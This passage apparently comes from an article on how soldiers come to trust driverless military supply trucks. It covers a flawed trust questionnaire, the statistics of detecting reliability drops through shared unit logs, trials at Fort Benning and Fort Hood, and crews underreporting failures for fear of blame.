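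Mezzacappa and colleagues also had trouble with their questionnaire, which they had designed for soldiers because existing trust scales came mainly from civilians. Some questions asked soldiers to compare an AI system with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier they rely on. A statistical analysis sorted the answers into four groups. Three concerned whether the machine followed the mission plan, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because it contained positive questions about trust that counted against the overall score. The researchers concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly.

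The first three groups may still be useful if researchers keep them separate, because a crew can believe a truck will deliver its load and still think it is dangerous to stand near.

### Sharing records across a unit

A unit can learn much more about its vehicles than a single crew can if it keeps good records. In the earlier example, a crew making one run a day could easily go ten days without noticing that its truck's reliability had fallen from 95 to 85 per cent. A company with twelve convoys would record 120 runs in the same period. Suppose all twelve use the same software on similar ground, and the company investigates whenever it records more than ten failures. It would detect the drop about 98 per cent of the time, and would investigate about 4 per cent of the time if reliability had not changed.

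A shared log also avoids some of the problems with hearsay. It lists each failure once, however many people talk about it, and includes successes that nobody would mention in conversation. If it also records conditions and causes, soldiers who rarely use the trucks can learn, for example, that eight of the last ten failures happened in mud, instead of just hearing that the trucks are bad.

To compare trust with performance, the company would also need short trust ratings from its soldiers, including those who have only watched or heard about the trucks. If soldiers who have only watched the trucks trust them much more than the crews do, the crews may know about failures that aren't visible from outside. Leaders shouldn't be able to tell who gave each rating, because soldiers might otherwise say what they think their commander wants to hear.

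The current trials at Fort Benning and Fort Hood could provide such records on a larger scale, but Nieberg describes plans to test the vehicles' safety, not soldiers' trust in them. The companies' own teams delivered the vehicles to Fort Benning. People will drive them manually to map routes, and tests with a safety driver aboard will follow before any driverless trips. One company plans to let soldiers request rides through an app. Those soldiers would decide only whether to get in, and would probably see few of the errors that a safety driver corrected during testing.

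Crews may leave needless stops out of a shared log because they are so common, and near misses because they fear blame. If a platoon's leader criticises crews for every failure, they may report fewer of them, making the platoon's trucks appear to be the most reliable in the company. The company could check for this by comparing the crews' entries with the trucks' own records of stops and takeovers, though neither would show an obstacle that both the truck and its crew had missed.
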